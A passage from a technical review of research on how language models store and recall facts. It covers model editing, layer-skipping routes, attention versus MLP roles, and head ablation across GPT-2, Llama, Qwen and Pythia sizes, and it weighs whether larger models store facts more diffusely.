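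The paper tested this account on GPT-2 XL. In layers 20 to 35, a ROME edit was nearly equivalent to changing the MLP's intermediate vector along a single direction. Part of that direction did not affect the output of the unedited W_proj. With this part removed, the new answer's probability rose by less than a thousandth of the possible increase. The edit thus relied on information about the subject that was present in the layer but unused by the original weights.

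The paper found an effective direction of this kind even after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, in a different task where GPT-2 Small has to work out which of two people receives an object. So a successful edit in a layer is weak evidence that the layer stored the fact before the edit.

Yang and colleagues found similar evidence in a larger search for the best place to fine-tune. They trained 160 locations in Llama-3-8B separately on the same 1,000 zsRE facts. Edit success was close to 100% almost everywhere, including in the attention components, with occasional drops when they trained a whole layer, a whole attention component or a whole MLP. Training W_proj gave the most consistent results.

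Nearly every location could learn the new answers, but the original facts can't all have been stored in every one of them. A successful edit therefore shows that a location can learn a new answer, not that it held the old one. For the same reason, the 72B model's edit success after 1,000 edits to a single matrix doesn't show that it stores facts locally, nor does the fall in its paraphrase generalization show that it stores them diffusely.

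Wang and Veitch (2025) make the argument more general in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* They adapted standard alignment training to find the best possible edit at a chosen location, and found a case where edits at random locations worked as well as training the full model. They conclude that a successful local edit provides little or no evidence that the location encodes the behaviour.

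Location can still affect how good an edit is. In Yang and colleagues' search, training later layers best preserved general abilities, although training early layers worked best for rewordings. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) compared ways of choosing which components to train when editing or removing facts. Edits to the components that look up facts held better across prompt formats, were harder to reverse by retraining the old fact, and had fewer side effects. Edits were less robust when tracing-like methods chose the components by their effect on the output. Knowing where a fact is stored can therefore still help an editor, even though tracing does not predict edit success.

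### Several routes to one fact

If a model stored redundant copies of a fact, different sets of its layers could each produce the right answer. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* searched for such sets in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, using 2,000 CounterFact facts for each model.

For the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the search first finds the earliest layer after which the model can stop processing the name and still answer "German". On average, this was layer 4.6 in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen. The search then tries to skip as many of the earlier layers as it can by replacing their states with those from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the answer is still "German", the model did not need those layers. The search ends with a minimal set of layers, where removing any one of them loses the answer.

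The minimal sets contained about five layers in Llama and seven in Qwen, so most facts needed processing by several layers. In Qwen, 78.6% of the sets skipped at least one layer, compared with 33.1% in Llama, so the term "non-contiguous" in the paper's title describes only a minority of its Llama results.

When the search allowed routes to end later, it found a different set for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternatives were longer and ended around layers 14 and 18. In about a third of cases, joining the start of one route to the end of the other also worked. The search greedily takes the longest possible skip at each step, so it has probably missed other routes.

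This is good evidence that the models can compute the same answer in more than one way, but weaker evidence that they store separate copies of a fact, because two sets of layers count as different even if they share some layers. The later routes also appear only when researchers interfere with the earlier one, and the paper does not determine whether the model uses them on ordinary text. Their position also depends on the method. Filling the skipped layers with the subject's own latest state, rather than with states about another person, moved the average end of the alternative routes to layers 18 and 21.

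An edit in the early layers could leave a later route to the old answer intact, which might explain why some rewordings bring the old answer back. This is only a guess, because the paper did not edit any models. It also tested one size in each family, and the difference between Llama and Qwen at 8 billion parameters shows how much recall can vary without any change in size.

### Recall through attention

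Early MLPs are less dominant in some newer models than in those Meng and colleagues studied. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) traced 17 models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, using 100 facts that each model got right. In GPT and Llama models, restoring the early MLPs at the last subject token generally had the strongest effect. In Qwen2.5 models and DeepSeek-R1 models distilled into Qwen, restoring early attention also had a strong effect. DeepSeek's distilled Llama model behaved like other Llama models, so the base model mattered more than DeepSeek's training.

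A second test gave a different result. Choe and colleagues restored the clean state but kept one component in its corrupted condition, choosing the layer where that component's effects were most concentrated. They then measured how much of the restored effect disappeared:

| Model | Attention kept corrupted (% lost) | MLP kept corrupted (% lost) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3 | 69.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10.8 | 89.4 |
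| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8.3 | 83.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1 | 83.6 |

By this measure, the MLPs matter far more than attention even in the Qwen models. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates the importance of attention because information can flow around a blocked attention layer. In a third test, they set the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the last subject token and counted how many of the model's top 50 next words were related to the subject. Zeroing early attention layers greatly reduced this count in most Qwen models.

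They conclude that Qwen models store many facts in early attention, and that editors should target attention there. But the third test doesn't show that attention stores the facts, because it also has to bring the rest of a name to its last token, and without that step the model can't recall the city, wherever it stores the fact. Editors don't need to avoid MLPs in Qwen models either, since LocFT-BF's edits to a single MLP matrix succeeded in every Qwen2.5 model that Yang and colleagues tried.

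The role of attention did not grow steadily with size. Early attention had clear effects in GPT-2 Large but not in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium or the larger GPT-2 XL. In the third test, attention mattered most in Llama-3.2-3B, while the MLPs mattered most in Llama-3.1-8B. The GPT-2 results also count against the idea that shallow models rely more on attention, because GPT-2 Small and Medium have fewer layers than GPT-2 Large.

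Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, comes closest to measuring diffuseness by model size, though only for attention. Each attention component consists of parallel units called heads. Venkatesh disabled heads one after another, most damaging first, until the model had lost 80% of its accuracy on a set of simple facts. The more heads this takes, the more diffuse the recall. To keep the facts comparable, one version of the test used only the 84 facts that all three Pythia models knew:

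| Model | Heads in the model | Heads disabled, shared facts | Share of all heads | Heads disabled, all facts the model knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 135 | 94% | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 50 | 13% | 36 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 93 | 9% | 4 |

The number of heads involved in recall falls and then rises as the models grow, so it shows no clear trend. Those heads make up a shrinking share of all heads, so recall becomes more concentrated by that measure.

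In Pythia-6.9B, disabling 4 heads was enough to cause an 80% loss on the 357 facts the model could recall, but the same loss on the 84 shared facts took 93 heads. Even the smallest model could recall those 84, so they are probably very common facts, which a model might be able to retrieve in many ways. The two results are compatible, because an 80% loss on 357 facts leaves about 71 right answers, and most of these could be shared facts. Larger models can recall more obscure facts, so if a study tests each model on every fact it can recall, a difference caused by the facts could look like an effect of model size.

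Disabling a single head was enough in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B. For the 0.5B model, Venkatesh reports one head in the results table but eight in the text. These counts are not comparable with Pythia's because Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which six or seven heads share some of their weights. Disabling the shared weights affects all of those heads.

Venkatesh interprets the results as a sudden change between 0.5B and 1.5B parameters, after which recall depends on one bottleneck in the first layer. Disabling all attention in that layer removed 36.4% of the 0.5B model's accuracy, 97.2% of the 1.5B model's and 92.8% of the 7B model's. But the two larger models also depended on a first-layer head to work out who receives an object, a task that needs no stored facts. So the bottleneck is more likely to be a general step in reading the prompt than a place where facts are stored.

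### Separating size from everything else

To isolate the effect of size, a study would need models from one family with the same number of layers, and facts to which those models give similar probabilities, because confidence also affects tracing results. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* expressed each tracing effect as a share of the probability lost to noise, then split each model's facts into thirds by the unedited model's confidence. From the least to the most confident third, the peak effect rose from 72.6% to 85.9% in Llama-3-8B and from 72.0% to 77.0% in Qwen2.5-7B, but it stayed in the same place. A larger model could therefore look more localized only because it is more confident about its facts.

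The same paper also shows how to control for this. It paired each ordinary model with a masked diffusion model of the same size and depth, and compared them on facts of similar confidence. LLaDA's peak was still only 18% to 57% as high as Llama-3-8B's, which the paper takes to mean that LLaDA's recall is more spread out. In this comparison, then, the kind of training made a large difference at a fixed size. No one has applied the same controls to models of different sizes:

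| Study | Sizes compared within a family | Same number of layers | Control for facts or confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | Three GPT-2 models | No | Similar prompts, but not similar confidence |
| Choe and colleagues | Up to five | Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B | None beyond choosing facts each model knows |
| Venkatesh | Three in each of two families | Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B | The same facts, but not similar confidence |
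| *Factual Retrieval in LLMs* | None | No | None beyond choosing facts each model knows |
| *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* | None | Yes | Similar confidence |

The best existing comparison is between Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, which both have 28 layers. On the facts that all three Qwen2.5 models knew, disabling one attention head was enough to break recall in both. If recall were spread over more heads in the 7B model, this test should have shown it. But the test covers only attention, and the head it disables may have little to do with stored facts.

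The claim that larger models store facts more diffusely therefore has little direct support. Recall takes several layers in every model examined closely, and at least two 8B models can reach the same answer by different routes, but no study shows either property growing with size. A fair test could trace the MLPs of the same two Qwen2.5 models on facts they predict with equal confidence, replacing subjects instead of adding noise and restoring one layer at a time. That test would cover only a fivefold range of sizes, and the largest model in any of these tracing studies has 20 billion parameters.
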